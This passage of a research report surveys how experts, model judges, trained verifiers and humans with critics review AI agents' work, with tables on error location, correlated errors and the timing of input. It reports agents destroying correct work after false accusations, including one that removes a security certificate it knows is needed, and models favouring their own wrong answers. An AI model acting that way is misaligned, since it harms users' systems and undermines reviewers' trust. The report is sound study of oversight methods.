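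Experts are less reliable when the question itself is hard. *FindTheFlaws* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) had doctors answer 319 medical exam questions and assess a model's explanations. The researchers had chosen the questions so that the model got 80% of them wrong. The doctors could search the internet and spent a median of 29 minutes per question, yet each agreed with the official answer only 51–59% of the time. Some disagreements may reflect mistakes in the official answers, or differences between British and American practice.

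Experts also disagreed about individual steps. Two doctors read 2,383 sentences of AI-written arguments about surgery. At least one of them objected to 1,077 sentences, but both objected to only 598. If only one doctor had reviewed the arguments, the sentences marked as faulty would have depended considerably on which doctor it was.

The crowd workers who caught 82% of the digit errors had an easier task than the doctors, and they could see the right answer. An expert's time is therefore probably better spent looking for errors that can't be found by comparing the work with a source document, such as a missing part of the market, than checking copied figures.

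### When should reviewers see the steps?

The best reason to show the steps is that a reviewer usually needs them to find and fix an error. Hiding them can also conceal mistakes that would otherwise be obvious. In *Understanding User Experiences of Computer Use Agents* (2025), a participant who had not turned on previews of the agent's actions did not notice that it had put four croissants in the shopping cart.

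Reading a plausible series of steps can persuade a reviewer to accept a wrong answer, especially when the steps are long, sound confident and contain nothing the reviewer can test. Reviewers who can judge the answer independently, as Zhu and colleagues' students often could, also gain the least from reading an explanation first.

Steps are most useful when they are short and each one leads to evidence from outside the agent's account. Someone who doesn't know the bicycle trade should have the source table beside each figure. An expert could write down a rough estimate of the market and a list of what the report should cover before reading the agent's reasoning. None of these experiments tested that order, but it would give the expert a chance to think of leasing schemes before reading a plan that leaves them out.

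## When can a second model do the review?

A second model can read every step of a long run for much less than it would cost to have an expert do it. The easiest task for the model is deciding whether the run went wrong. Finding the first mistake is harder, and fixing it well enough for the run to succeed is harder still. A model that can only tell that something went wrong could warn the bicycle maker not to rely on the market report, but somebody else would have to find out what was wrong with it.

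### Detecting, locating and repairing a mistake

*Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* tested six large models as judges on TRAVERSE. Each judge read a complete run and gave the number of the first wrong step, or answered that there was none. Annotators had marked a mistake in 306 of the 600 software runs and 541 of the 721 computer-use runs. The last column of the table is derived from the published results.

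| Judge | First mistake located, software | First mistake located, computer use | Faulty software runs flagged | Sound software runs flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 26.8% | 29.9% | 71% | 48% |
| GPT-5.5 | 21.9% | 32.3% | 82% | 55% |
| Qwen 3.5-397B | 19.1% | 22.7% | 74% | 54% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 17.9% | 27.7% | 66% | 39% |
| Gemini 3.0 Flash | 12.1% | 32.2% | 62% | 34% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 7.2% | 24.6% | 32% | 17% |

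No judge located the first mistake in more than a third of the runs in either domain, but an approximate location can still help a human reviewer. GPT-5.5 came within three steps of the mistake in 49% of the faulty software runs and 54% of the faulty computer-use runs, so a reviewer who read the three steps on either side of its answer would find the mistake about half the time.

The researchers concluded that detection is much easier than location, based on F1 scores, which combine the share of faulty runs that a judge flags with the share of its flags that are right. The best F1 scores were 69.9% for software and 88.2% for computer use, but so many runs were faulty that flagging every one would have scored 68% and 86%. The last two columns of the table are more informative. The gap between them is only 15 to 28 percentage points for every judge, so the judges differed more in how readily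 they flagged runs than in how well they told faulty runs from sound ones.

Judges did much better on short runs of biological data analysis, which averaged nine steps. GPT-5.5 located the first mistake in 24 of 38 flawed runs and wrongly flagged only 7 of 64 sound ones. These runs differed from the others in subject as well as length, but within each domain, judges also located the first mistake less accurately on longer runs. The strongest models available at the end of 2026 are newer than all six judges and may do better.

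Repairing a failed run takes more than locating the error. Restarting the agent at a marked step did not help in Shen and colleagues' experiment, and the models that supplied better actions in Canale and Soulis's work had information that the run had failed.

### A small verifier trained to find mistakes

TRAVERSE also trained Scout, a verifier with 4 billion parameters, to judge every step of a run. The training data had 2,416 software and computer-use runs with a label on each step but no reasons for the labels, so Gemini 3 Flash was shown the labels and wrote an analysis of each run. TRAVERSE kept only the analyses whose verdicts all matched the labels. Scout first learned to imitate these analyses, using 1,904 of the runs. In a second stage, it wrote four analyses of its own for each run, and training reinforced those that earned a higher reward than the others.

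For a run that contains a mistake, the main part of the reward is

R<sub>c</sub> × R<sub>i</sub>

where R<sub>c</sub> is the share of correct steps that Scout labels correct, and R<sub>i</sub> is the share of incorrect steps that it labels incorrect. These shares are called recalls. The table shows why the researchers multiplied them instead of taking their average, for a run with 26 correct steps and four incorrect ones.

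| Scout's labels | R<sub>c</sub> | R<sub>i</sub> | Average | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every step correct | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.50 | 0.00 |
| Every step incorrect | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.00 |
| Two mistakes found, two correct steps flagged | 0.92 | 0.50 | 0.71 | 0.46 |

The product gives a verifier no reward unless it finds at least one mistake and leaves at least one correct step alone, whereas the average would give it half marks for approving everything. Requiring every label to be right would also avoid rewarding blanket approval, but one wrong label in a long run would then reduce the reward to zero, and Scout would rarely get a useful signal.

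The product has a similar weakness early in training. If all four analyses miss every mistake, they all score zero and Scout cannot learn which was best. The researchers therefore gave the step score a weight of 0.7 and added 0.3 for a correct verdict on the whole run. For runs without mistakes, the step score is 1 if Scout approves every step and 0 otherwise.

The researchers tested Scout in use by having it choose among several finished attempts at the same task. On the 89 command-line tasks in Terminal-Bench 2.0, a single attempt by Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded 81.8% of the time. Choosing with Scout raised that to 90.2%, or about seven more tasks. On the 500 software repairs in SWE-bench Verified, success rose from 75.6% to 78.0%, only 1.2 points above the best single agent, Gemini 3.5 Flash, at 76.8%. Gemini 3.1 Pro, choosing from the same attempts, reached 84.3% on Terminal-Bench and 75.8%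 on SWE-bench.

Scout probably helped more on command-line tasks because it had trained mostly on command-line runs. It raised success from 50.1% to 53.2% on biological data analysis, which was absent from its training. Choosing an attempt requires only an overall score, so these gains don't show that Scout can locate the step a person should correct. However, the researchers report that it located first mistakes better than much larger judge models on runs kept out of its training. The bicycle maker would need a large collection of reports with labelled steps to train a similar verifier for market reports.

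### Errors that two reviewers both miss

The bicycle maker could also add a second model to catch what the first one misses. Suppose two reviewers each miss 30% of errors. If their misses are independent, together they miss 9% (0.3 × 0.3), so the second reviewer catches another 21 errors in every 100. If they miss exactly the same errors, the second reviewer catches no additional errors.

Between these extremes, the result depends on the correlation ρ between their misses, which is 0 if they are independent and 1 if they are identical. If each reviewer misses a share q of the errors, the share that both miss is

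q<sup>2</sup> + ρ × q × (1 − q)

*Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) measured this correlation for GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, which come from different companies. The models judged which of two responses was better and were right 91–93% of the time. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.56, and they erred together 7.7 times as often as they would if their errors were independent. At that correlation, two reviewers who each miss 30% of errors would both miss about 21%. The second would catch about nine more errors in every 100, less than half as many as an independent reviewer would. Choosing between two responses is a different task from finding errors in a report, so the figure is only a rough guide.

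Choosing a second model from another company did not make errors more independent. On the same test, the average error correlation was 0.42 between leading models from different companies and 0.40 between three Gemini models. A reviewer that makes different mistakes must also be accurate enough to be useful. The error correlation between leading models and small open models was much lower, at 0.07, but the small models were right only about 66% of the time. A vote among eleven models of both kinds was right 91.5% of the time, compared with 93.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 alone.

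The same problem limits larger panels. For n judges whose errors have an average correlation of ρ, the number of independent judges that would provide equally precise information is roughly

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven families judge how two sentences relate, for example whether the second follows from the first or contradicts it. The average correlation between judges was 0.39, which makes the nine worth about 2.2 independent judges. Adding more judges with the same correlation could not raise that number above 2.6. The panel's majority was right 72.0% of the time, compared with 71.8% for the best single model. Independent judges of the same quality would have reached about 94%. Even when all nine agreed, they were wrong 9% of the time. The answer counted as correct was the one most of 100 people had chosen, so some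 of these errors may have been defensible readings.

Models also tend to choose the same wrong answer. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they gave the same answer about 60% of the time, compared with the 33% expected from random wrong answers. More accurate models shared more of their errors. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found a rate of 87% on legal questions. A vote among its 15 models was right 84.3% of the time, less often than the best single model (90.5%), although at least one model had the right answer to 98.4% of the questions.

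A firm that uses several models could therefore look something up when they disagree, without treating agreement as proof. For example, somebody should check the trade statistics if three models give different estimates of cargo bike sales. Even if all three give 48,000, that figure could be wrong because the models may share an error.

### Should the reviewer be a different model from the author?

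When a model reviews its own work, the misconception that caused an error is likely to affect the review too. Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, tested 37 open models as authors and reviewers on nine sets of problems. They measured verifier gain, the accuracy of the answers a reviewer accepts minus the accuracy of all the author's answers. Suppose an author is right 60% of the time and a reviewer accepts 90% of the right answers. If the reviewer also accepts 40% of the wrong answers, 77% of the accepted answers are right, a gain of 17 points. If it accepts 70% of the wrong answers, the gain falls to 6 points.

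Review produced the largest gains when the reviewer came from another model family and the smallest when a model reviewed its own work. Models that were better at solving the problems were more likely to accept wrong answers from themselves or from related models. Some newer models already checked their work while writing it, which left less for a second check to find. Qwen3 models used phrases such as "let me check" in 96% of their solutions, while the older Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 models did so in 1–2%. Gains were larger in mathematics and logic than in other subjects.

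*Verification Mirage* (2026) found the same bias in questions about medical images. Every model accepted its own wrong answers more readily than those of other models, even though it did not know which model had written them. These results support using a different model as the reviewer instead of having a model review its own work. The second model can still miss much of what the first one missed, because models from different companies share many errors, as Hossain and colleagues found.

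Song (2026), in *When Does a Second Model Help?*, compared the two kinds of reviewer directly by planting five errors in each of 30 programs, tutorials and presentation scripts written by Claude Opus 4.6. A fresh session of the same model found 56 of the 150 errors, and GPT-5.4 found 64. Both found 35 of the same errors, so together they found 85, or 56.7%, compared with 42.7% for two fresh sessions of Claude. If Claude's and GPT-5.4's misses had been independent, together they would have found about 96 errors.

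The advantage may have come from GPT-5.4 being a better reviewer, not just a different one. On the 29 pieces where the comparison was possible, two reviews by GPT-5.4 found 52% of the errors and the mixed pair found 57%, but that difference could be due to chance. A small model from another company did no better than Claude reviewing its own work. Claude did better on programs and GPT-5.4 did better on tutorials, so the best reviewer may depend on the type of work. Software matched the reviewers' comments to the planted errors by location and keywords, and nobody checked the matches by hand.

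A model can still improve its own work if the review brings in something new. *VeriHarness* (2026) describes how comparing several attempts reveals where they disagree, and how a narrower instruction to test one claim can prompt the model to look up a source it had not opened. In the market report, such a check could catch 43,000 miscopied as 48,000. But if every attempt leaves out leasing schemes, comparing them will not reveal the omission.

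Review may also become harder as the models being reviewed improve. In *Hard2Verify* (2025), which used difficult mathematics, GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 all identified errors more easily in Claude Sonnet 4's work than in the work of the two stronger models. A firm that measures how well a reviewer checks one agent's reports should measure it again after changing the agent.

### When a false alarm damages correct work

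Model reviewers flag a lot of correct work, and the harm depends on what the agent does next. In September 2026, *You're Right, Let Me Fix It* (Mao, Qian and colleagues) tested how agents respond to false accusations, using 365 tasks and 14 models. Each agent started with correct work, either its own or inherited from an earlier session, and was then falsely told that the work had caused a problem. The files contained evidence supporting the work, but the fact that would settle the matter was on a system the agent could not reach. The right response was to leave the work alone and ask for that fact.

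Agents damaged correct work in 12.5% of runs with Claude Sonnet 5, 19.7% with Claude Opus 5, 48.2% with GPT-5.6 Sol and 60.1% with MiniMax-M2.7. In one case, a manager blamed a website's security certificate for an error. GPT-5.6 Sol acknowledged that there was no replacement and that removing the certificate would disable secure connections, but removed it anyway. Stronger models often damaged work after finding the evidence that supported it, so being able to find evidence is not enough to keep an agent from damaging correct work.

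These rates correspond to M in the formula for marginal accuracy, the chance that a false alarm turns a correct result into a wrong one. Suppose that 30% of an agent's runs contain a harmful error and that a reviewer, like GPT-5.5 on software, flags 82% of the faulty runs and 55% of the sound ones. If the agent repairs 44% of the faulty runs that the reviewer flags, as in Tanveer's experiment with an outside reviewer, the gain is

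0.30 × 0.82 × 0.44 = 10.8 points

The reviewer also raises a false alarm in 0.70 × 0.55, or 38.5%, of all runs. If the agent responds by making 12.5% of these correct answers wrong, the false alarms lower accuracy by 4.8 points, and the review is still worthwhile. If it makes 48.2% of them wrong, the loss is 18.6 points, and the review makes the results worse overall.

The example combines figures from different kinds of work, and Mao and colleagues chose accusations that the agent could not check. A software agent can often reject a false alarm by running a test, and the model in Tanveer's experiment usually kept its correct answer. The market report is closer to Mao and colleagues' tasks if the reviewer questions a figure whose source the agent can no longer open.

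Two safeguards worked well in tests with GPT-5.6 Sol and MiniMax-M3. Mao and colleagues instructed the agents not to undo verified work unless they could cite new, checkable evidence. This reduced the share of damaged runs from 41.9% to 13.2%. A program that blocked irreversible actions when an agent seemed to be accepting blame without evidence reduced it to 10.8%. The bicycle maker could likewise require a reviewer to cite the source table before the agent changes a figure. Such a rule could also block some justified corrections, which the tests could not measure because they included only false accusations.

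### Reviewing code, proofs and manuscripts

The format of the work can affect whether model review helps. In *Ramanujan Challenge Results*, Sorani, Narayanan and colleagues (2026) had to judge 137 solutions to research problems in number theory. Each solution contained a written proof, and most included code that checked calculations or formalised the argument. Three models graded the solutions as correct, partial or seriously flawed, first unaided and then with a review pipeline. The pipeline ran the code, recorded what happened, summarised the code and the proof separately, and listed conflicts between them.

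| | Code, without pipeline | Code, with pipeline | Proofs, without pipeline | Proofs, with pipeline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement with human grades | 54.2% | 63.3% | 66.2% | 63.3% |
| Flawed or partial work graded correct, as a share of all grades | 23.6% | 11.7% | 7.1% | 4.9% |

The pipeline helped with code but not with written proofs. It made the models stricter about proofs, so they accepted fewer flawed ones but failed to recognise 35.8% of the correct ones, up from 28.4%. The models had shown little skill at grading code without the pipeline, because a model that always answered "partial" would also have agreed with the human grades 54.2% of the time.

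One likely reason for the contrast is that running code produces new evidence, whereas summarising a proof only produces another text, which may leave out the step that fails. Sorani and colleagues did not test the parts of the pipeline separately, so they could not confirm this. Only one person graded each part of a solution, and the graders had read AI summaries, which may have made them more likely to agree with the pipeline.

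A reviewer has to compare a manuscript's text, tables and figures. In August 2026, Alharbi tested two models on 165 papers submitted to a machine-learning conference (*Do large language models scrutinise what they review?*). Alharbi inserted 145 errors into 55 of the papers, such as a number in the abstract that contradicted a table. The models detected 12.1% of the errors when asked for an ordinary review and 22.2% when told to check claims against the results.

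The models also gave nearly every paper a good score. Human reviewers gave average scores of 3.4 to clearly rejected papers and 6.8 to clearly accepted ones, while the models' average scores for the same text ranged only from 7.0 to 7.2. Adding the figures raised the scores but lowered the detection rate. When the models had only the text, half of their reviews described figures they had not received.

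Both models, Qwen2.5-VL-72B and Pixtral-Large, are much weaker than current ones, and the study did not measure how many of the planted errors people would find. A short instruction to compare particular parts nearly doubled detection, which is the study's most useful result for choosing a review method. A bicycle maker should ask a model to compare each figure in the market report with its source, not just to review the report.

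### People working with model critics

A model critic can also point out possible errors for a person to judge. In early experiments by Saunders and colleagues (2022), which Recchia and colleagues summarise, people found about 50% more flaws in summaries when they could read a model's critiques. Bowman and colleagues (2022) found that people who could talk to a model answered difficult questions better than either people or the model alone. For some questions, the people could not read the whole story the question was about, so the model had information they lacked.

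*LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024) tested OpenAI's CriticGPT as a code reviewer. The model caught more bugs than the people OpenAI paid to review code, but it also reported bugs that did not exist. People working with the model caught about as many bugs as the model alone and reported fewer false ones.

Newer results are more mixed. When Recchia and colleagues tested models as critics on difficult questions in 2025, experts still did better than the best model in some combinations of subject and task. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues' display did not help people catch more wrong answers. It was a weaker aid than a critic because it organised the agent's work without presenting arguments against it.

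People may add more variety to a review than another model would. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found an average correlation of 0.77 between the forecasting errors of three models, compared with a typical 0.1–0.3 for human forecasters. The comparison does not measure the correlation between a person's errors and a model's, which is what matters when a person reviews a model's work.

Suppose an expert catches 60% of the errors in a market report and a model catches 70%. If their misses are independent, together they catch 88 of every 100 errors, 28 of which only the model catches. But if the expert wrongly dismisses half of those 28, the pair catches 74, hardly more than the model alone. If the expert instead accepts every comment, all the model's false alarms get through. The pair does best when the expert can check each comment quickly, for example by comparing a copied figure with its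 source table. It takes more knowledge to judge a comment that the plan should have included leasing schemes, but an expert who had not thought of them may recognise at once that the comment is right.

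## Is human input worth more in the brief, in the plan or during the work?

If the bicycle maker had mentioned leasing schemes in the brief, nobody would have had to spot their absence from the plan. People can also step in after the agent has started, by editing its plan or checking its actions. Experiments suggest that providing a fact the agent needs but doesn't have usually helps most at the start. When people know nothing the agent doesn't, having them review its plan has shown no reliable benefit and sometimes makes a good plan worse.

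### Supplying a missing fact early or late

*Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (Gulati, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) measured how the value of supplying a missing fact changes during a run. It used 84 tasks from which other researchers had removed part of the brief. The tasks came from the benchmarks MCP-Atlas (short tasks with online tools), TheAgentCompany (office work in a simulated firm) and SWE-Bench Pro (software repair).

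The missing part could be a goal, an input, a constraint or context. In the market report, the goal would be what to deliver, such as a recommendation or only an estimate of the market. An input would be the trade statistics to use, a constraint might be to ignore bikes above a certain price, and context might be that the firm already supplies a leasing company.

Each agent worked with the full brief, with an incomplete brief, and with an incomplete brief followed by a message that supplied the missing fact. The message arrived after 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% of the average number of actions the same model had needed with the full brief. It read like a user's afterthought, for example "By the way, please give me the result in CSV format." The agents could not ask questions. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash worked on all three benchmarks and DeepSeek V3.2 on MCP-Atlas only, for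 a total of 6,048 runs.

Each model tried each task three times in each condition. The scores below are the share of task-and-model pairs with at least one success in the three attempts, so they overstate how often a single attempt would succeed.

| When the agent got the fact | Goal, MCP-Atlas | Input, MCP-Atlas | Goal, SWE-Bench Pro | Constraint, SWE-Bench Pro | Input, SWE-Bench Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
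| In the full brief | 0.80 | 0.57 | 0.83 | 0.81 | 0.83 |
| At 10% | 0.78 | 0.46 | 0.86 | 0.81 | 1.00 |
| At 30% | 0.50 | 0.36 | 0.81 | 0.74 | 0.92 |
| At 50% | 0.44 | 0.36 | 0.67 | 0.74 | 0.79 |
| At 70% | 0.39 | 0.32 | 0.81 | 0.74 | 0.79 |
| At 90% | 0.39 | 0.25 | 0.71 | 0.68 | 0.75 |
| Never | 0.40 | 0.33 | 0.46 | 0.56 | 0.63 |
| Number of pairs | 18 | 28 | 21 | 31 | 24 |

On MCP-Atlas, supplying a missing goal 10% of the way through a run restored almost all the lost accuracy. Supplying it at 30% added only 10 percentage points, and from 70% onwards it added nothing. The curve for missing inputs is flatter, falling from 0.46 at 10% to 0.36 at 30% and 50%. Gulati and colleagues conclude that supplying a goal loses nearly all its value after the first tenth of a run, while supplying an input still helps somewhat until about halfway.

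The evidence for this contrast is weak. Inputs gave a smaller benefit early on, and both kinds of information lost about three quarters of their early benefit between 10% and 30%. On SWE-Bench Pro, goals kept more of their value than inputs did. A goal supplied at 90% still gave 25 of the 40 points it gave at 10%, compared with 12 of 37 for an input.

The samples are also small. The fall from 0.78 to 0.50 means agents succeeded on 9 pairs instead of 14, and several of those pairs share a task. TheAgentCompany's tasks were so hard that agents rarely succeeded even with the full brief (0.20 for the tasks with a missing goal), and timing could therefore make little difference there.

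MCP-Atlas runs took only 6 to 20 actions, so a message 10% of the way through nearly always arrived after the first action, and one at 30% arrived after one to six actions. The steep fall happened within those few actions, so it is hard to tell whether the owner of a 100-step market report has until step 10 to state the goal or only until the agent makes its first important choice.

### Why a late answer is worth less

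Gulati and colleagues explain the decline with a model of commitment. If G(t) is the gain in success from supplying a fact at time t, and C(t) is the share of the agent's actions so far that depend on that fact, then

G(t) ≤ G(0) × (1 − C(t))

On MCP-Atlas, agents scored 40 points lower when the goal was missing, so G(0) is 40. If three quarters of the actions so far rest on a wrong guess about the goal, supplying the actual goal can recover at most 10 points. The researchers did not measure C directly, so they could test only the general shape of the curves.

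They expected C to rise quickly for goals, because nearly everything an agent does depends on what it is trying to produce. In one MCP-Atlas task, the user wanted a file for a spreadsheet, but the request left out the format. By halfway, two of three models had built their work around a different format and had to discard three to five actions. By 90%, all three had finished a file in the wrong format.

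Missing inputs affect fewer steps, and agents can sometimes find them without help. When a brief did not say which table held the customer records, agents listed the tables and looked through them, which took extra actions but often led to the right table. An agent preparing the market report could find Dutch trade statistics by searching, but no search would reveal that the bicycle maker wanted only a market estimate.

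The formula has two weaknesses. If an agent's first action depends on the goal, C is already 1, which would make the goal worthless after one step. A more sensible definition of C would be the share of the whole task that the agent can no longer redo. The model also assumes that agents cannot undo committed actions, but an agent can rewrite a program or a report if it has time. This may be one reason late information remained useful on SWE-Bench Pro. Another is that a few of the software tasks took only one action with the full brief, so all five messages arrived at the same point.

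### Can a late answer do harm?

On SWE-Bench Pro, Gulati and colleagues found that a constraint supplied 90% of the way through a run gave a success rate of 0.68, compared with 0.56 without it. Late goals and inputs helped too. On MCP-Atlas, late goals made almost no difference. These results contradict the claim in their summary that supplying any kind of information after the middle of a run is worse than never supplying it.

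The clearest drop is for MCP-Atlas inputs at 90%, where success was 0.25, compared with 0.33 when agents never received the input. The difference is about two pairs out of 28 and could easily be chance. Late corrections can still cause errors in individual cases. When agents learned halfway through a budget report that all figures had to be in thousands, some made rounding and formatting errors as they converted their earlier work. If the bicycle maker remembers a price limit late, telling the agent is probably still worthwhile, but someone should check the recalculated figures.

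Every message in the experiment gave the agent a true fact it lacked. The results therefore show how much the fact helped, but not whether a reviewer would have noticed it was missing.

The agents often did not detect that information was missing, or detected it late. In another 300 sessions on TheAgentCompany, the instructions warned that the task might lack critical information and told the agent to ask the user for it. GPT-5.2 asked in 52% of its sessions, on average 43% of the way through. Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked in 23%, at about the halfway point, and Gemini 3 Flash never asked. GPT-5.2 asked more often than Claude but completed fewer of its sessions, 3% compared with 11%. Newer models may ask earlier, but the bicycle maker should not assume the brief is complete because an agent asks no questions.

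### Answering questions during research

*IDRBench* (Feng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to the market report because its agents search the web and write long reports. The researchers shortened 100 detailed research requests and paired each with a report written for the original request. A language model played the user and could see the paired report when answering the agent's questions. The researchers then scored how closely the agent's report matched the paired one in content and coverage.

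With two models and 30 of the tasks, they also allowed questions at only one stage.

| When the agent could ask | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Llama 4 Maverick |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 73.7 | 53.5 |
| While planning | 75.8 | 62.3 |
| During the research | 75.3 | 57.7 |
| Before writing the report | 74.3 | 55.2 |
| At all three stages | 78.4 | 63.2 |

For both models, planning was the best single stage for asking questions, even though it allowed only one round and research allowed three. That one round gave Llama about nine tenths of the benefit of asking at every stage. It gave Gemini less than half, so later questions must have drawn out something the first round had not.

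The score measures agreement with one acceptable report, not whether the facts or conclusions are right, so the table is better evidence about learning what a user wants than about accuracy. In the full set of tasks with seven models, asking questions improved the match in 74.4% of cases but worsened it in 19.9%. The choice of questions probably matters too. *Understanding DeepResearch via Reports* (2025) found that better opening questions were associated with better final reports, although a more capable system could produce both.

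### Editing the plan and checking the actions

Someone reviewing a plan, unlike someone answering a question, has to find out whether anything is wrong. *Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) tested plan review with 248 online participants and an agent built on GPT-3.5, a model far weaker than current ones. The agent wrote a plan for an everyday task and then carried it out in a simulation.

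One group of participants could edit the plan before the agent started, and a second could approve or change each action as the agent worked. A third group could do both, and a fourth could do neither. Each group had 60 to 64 people, and everyone worked on the same six tasks. The table shows the share of runs that ended with the correct result.

| Task | Agent's mistake | Neither | Actions only | Plan only | Both |
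|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exchange currency twice | Plan put both exchanges in one step | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.10 | 0.13 |
| Pay a credit card | Plan did not look up the full card number | 0.78 | 0.72 | 0.66 | 0.75 |
| Book a television repair | Plan had a needless last step | 0.44 | 0.42 | 0.36 | 0.52 |
| Set alarms | None | 0.95 | 0.89 | 0.75 | 0.82 |
| Book flights | None | 0.98 | 0.91 | 0.92 | 0.90 |
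| Plan a trip to Japan | Chose the wrong itinerary | 0.06 | 0.23 | 0.03 | 0.22 |
| Average | | 0.54 | 0.53 | 0.47 | 0.56 |

The differences between the averages are not statistically significant, but some individual tasks show clear effects. In the currency task, the agent could take only one action for each main step of the plan, so it bought euros and never sold the dollars. Participants could easily fix this by splitting the step, but the flaw was hard to notice in a list of steps that looked complete. Although the tutorial had explained the rule, only 10–13% of those who could edit the plan got the right result. Among participants who could not edit it, just 11% and 20% in the two groups said they distrusted the plan.

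In the alarm task, the plan was already correct, and editing it lowered accuracy from 0.95 to 0.75. Editing only the plan led to lower accuracy than no human involvement in five of the six tasks, including two whose plans had a flaw, but only the drop in the alarm task was statistically significant.

These results allow a rough calculation of when plan editing is worthwhile. Suppose that editing raised accuracy by 10 percentage points for every flawed plan, as it did in the currency task, and lowered it by 20 for every sound plan, as it did in the alarm task. Editing would then raise average accuracy only if more than two thirds of the plans were flawed. A better agent writes fewer flawed plans, so editing its plans would be more likely to lower average accuracy.

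Checking actions helped most with the trip to Japan. The plan was sound, but the agent usually chose the first itinerary it found, although the second matched the request. Accuracy rose from 0.06 to 0.23 when participants could check the agent's actions. They could compare a specific choice with the user's words, which is easier than predicting what a line in a plan will lead to. Even so, more than three quarters of participants got the wrong result.

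A perfect plan would not have prevented this kind of error. Across the study, about a third of the runs with a high-quality plan still failed, and nearly half of those failures happened because the agent filled in a wrong detail, such as the itinerary to book. Participants who could both edit the plan and check actions did better on average than those who could only edit the plan (0.56 compared with 0.47). They may have caught some of the problems their own edits had caused, but the study cannot confirm this.

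### Plans and newer agents

*From Plan to Action* (Liu, Dehghan and colleagues, 2026) helps explain why editing a plan can do harm. It analysed 21,120 runs in which agents tried to repair software under eight versions of a standard plan. The normal version had four steps: find the relevant code, write a test that reproduces the fault, change the code and check the result. All four models repaired fewer programs without a plan. Overall, removing one of the test-writing or checking steps did more harm than removing the whole plan, though part of the damage came from one model, DeepSeek-R1, which often sent commands in the wrong format.

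Adding a sensible step to the plan could also hurt. When the plan told agents to run the project's existing tests first, DeepSeek-V3 spent its effort setting up the tests and repaired fewer programs. Deleting a step could hurt too, since a step that looks redundant to a reader may be the one that makes the agent check its work. In He and colleagues' study, deletion was the most common structural edit, with 394 deletions, 183 additions and 126 splits.

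Repeating the unchanged plan to the agents every five steps raised the success rates of all four models, probably because the original instructions became less prominent as the record grew. The bicycle maker could have the agent reread the brief at intervals, which would take none of a reviewer's time.

An agent may follow an edited plan and still produce no better result. *The Default Trap* (Li, Ning and Kong, 2026) tested newer models, including GPT-5.6 Luna, on customer-service and office tasks, using pairs of plans that differed only in which of two useful pieces of information to look up first. In one set of 40 tasks, switching the order changed the agent's first choice almost every time. In full runs, however, the plans changed the success rate by −19.4 to +8.3 percentage points compared with no plan, depending on the model and task type. For the customer-service tasks, none of these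 changes was clearly distinguishable from zero.

Both orders were sensible, so there was little reason to expect a large gain from either. The same is true of many edits a reviewer might make to the market report. For example, telling the agent to collect prices before sales volumes will change what it does first but will not add leasing schemes to the report.

People also struggle to judge plans from models newer than GPT-3.5. In *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*, Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) gave 214 participants plans and drafts GPT-4o had written for five writing tasks. Three of the plans contained a planted error (a wrong step, a missing step or several irrelevant steps), and the drafts for those tasks carried the same errors. Participants judged these three tasks less accurately than the two without errors.

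Before giving their final judgement, some participants had to say what a step in the plan assumed. Others had to consider what would happen if a key step changed or failed, and the rest did both or neither. Naming assumptions led to the most accurate judgements, significantly better than the what-if exercise but not clearly better than no exercise.

A further analysis, which adjusted for differences between people and tasks, found instead that people who named assumptions were less accurate. It also found that judgements were more accurate on the tasks with errors, again the reverse of the plain averages. This analysis may have counted inaccurate judgements as accurate ones, which would explain both reversals. Until the researchers resolve the conflict, the exercise is worth trying because it takes little effort, but there is no firm evidence that it works. Participants also saw the finished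 draft alongside the plan, so the study does not show how well they would have judged the plan before the agent began.

### Adding facts and judging plans

Early input looks very valuable in Gulati and colleagues' experiment and almost useless in He and colleagues', because the people in the two experiments contributed different things. In the formula for marginal accuracy, a message that supplies the missing fact removes the problem of detection, because somebody has already found the gap, and the risk of a false alarm, because the fact is true. He and colleagues' participants had a complete brief that somebody else had written. They knew nothing about the user's wishes that the agent hadn't also read, so they could add accuracy only by finding a flaw in the plan, and most didn't find it.

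The bicycle maker is in a better position than those participants, having set the task and knowing why it matters. But a task's owner may not think of every requirement in advance. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues found that people's idea of a correct answer could change while they were reviewing an agent's work. *Plans Work in Mysterious Ways* (2026), a study of agents that edit spreadsheets, records whether users state each requirement unprompted, in reply to a question, after seeing a plan or only after seeing the agent's edits. A plan can therefore help its reader think of requirements, even if the reader is poor at finding flaws in it. The line "estimate sales through bicycle shops" might remind the bicycle maker that many cargo bikes reach riders through leasing companies.

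This suggests that a reviewer should check what the plan assumes about the goal, the market and the sources, and add any facts missing from the brief. The reviewer should change the order or number of steps only for a specific reason, such as knowing that the agent will skip one of two tasks that share a step. A reviewer who doesn't know the bicycle maker's aims or the Dutch market would probably add more by checking particular choices during the work. For example, if the agent finds two sets of sales figures and picks the one that includes ordinary electric bicycles, the reviewer can see from the brief that this choice doesn't match the request.

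## What happens when the same pipeline is reviewed at different stages?

The experiments on missing facts and on plan editing used different tasks and agents, so their results may differ for reasons other than when people stepped in. A fairer test keeps the pipeline and tasks the same and changes only which stages people review. *AutoResearchClaw* (Liu, Qiu et al., 2026) reports such a test on a 23-stage pipeline that turns a research idea into a finished paper. Guidance at both early and late stages led to more acceptable papers than guidance at either end alone, but the test covered only ten topics, which is too few to measure the differences well.

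### Seven patterns of guidance

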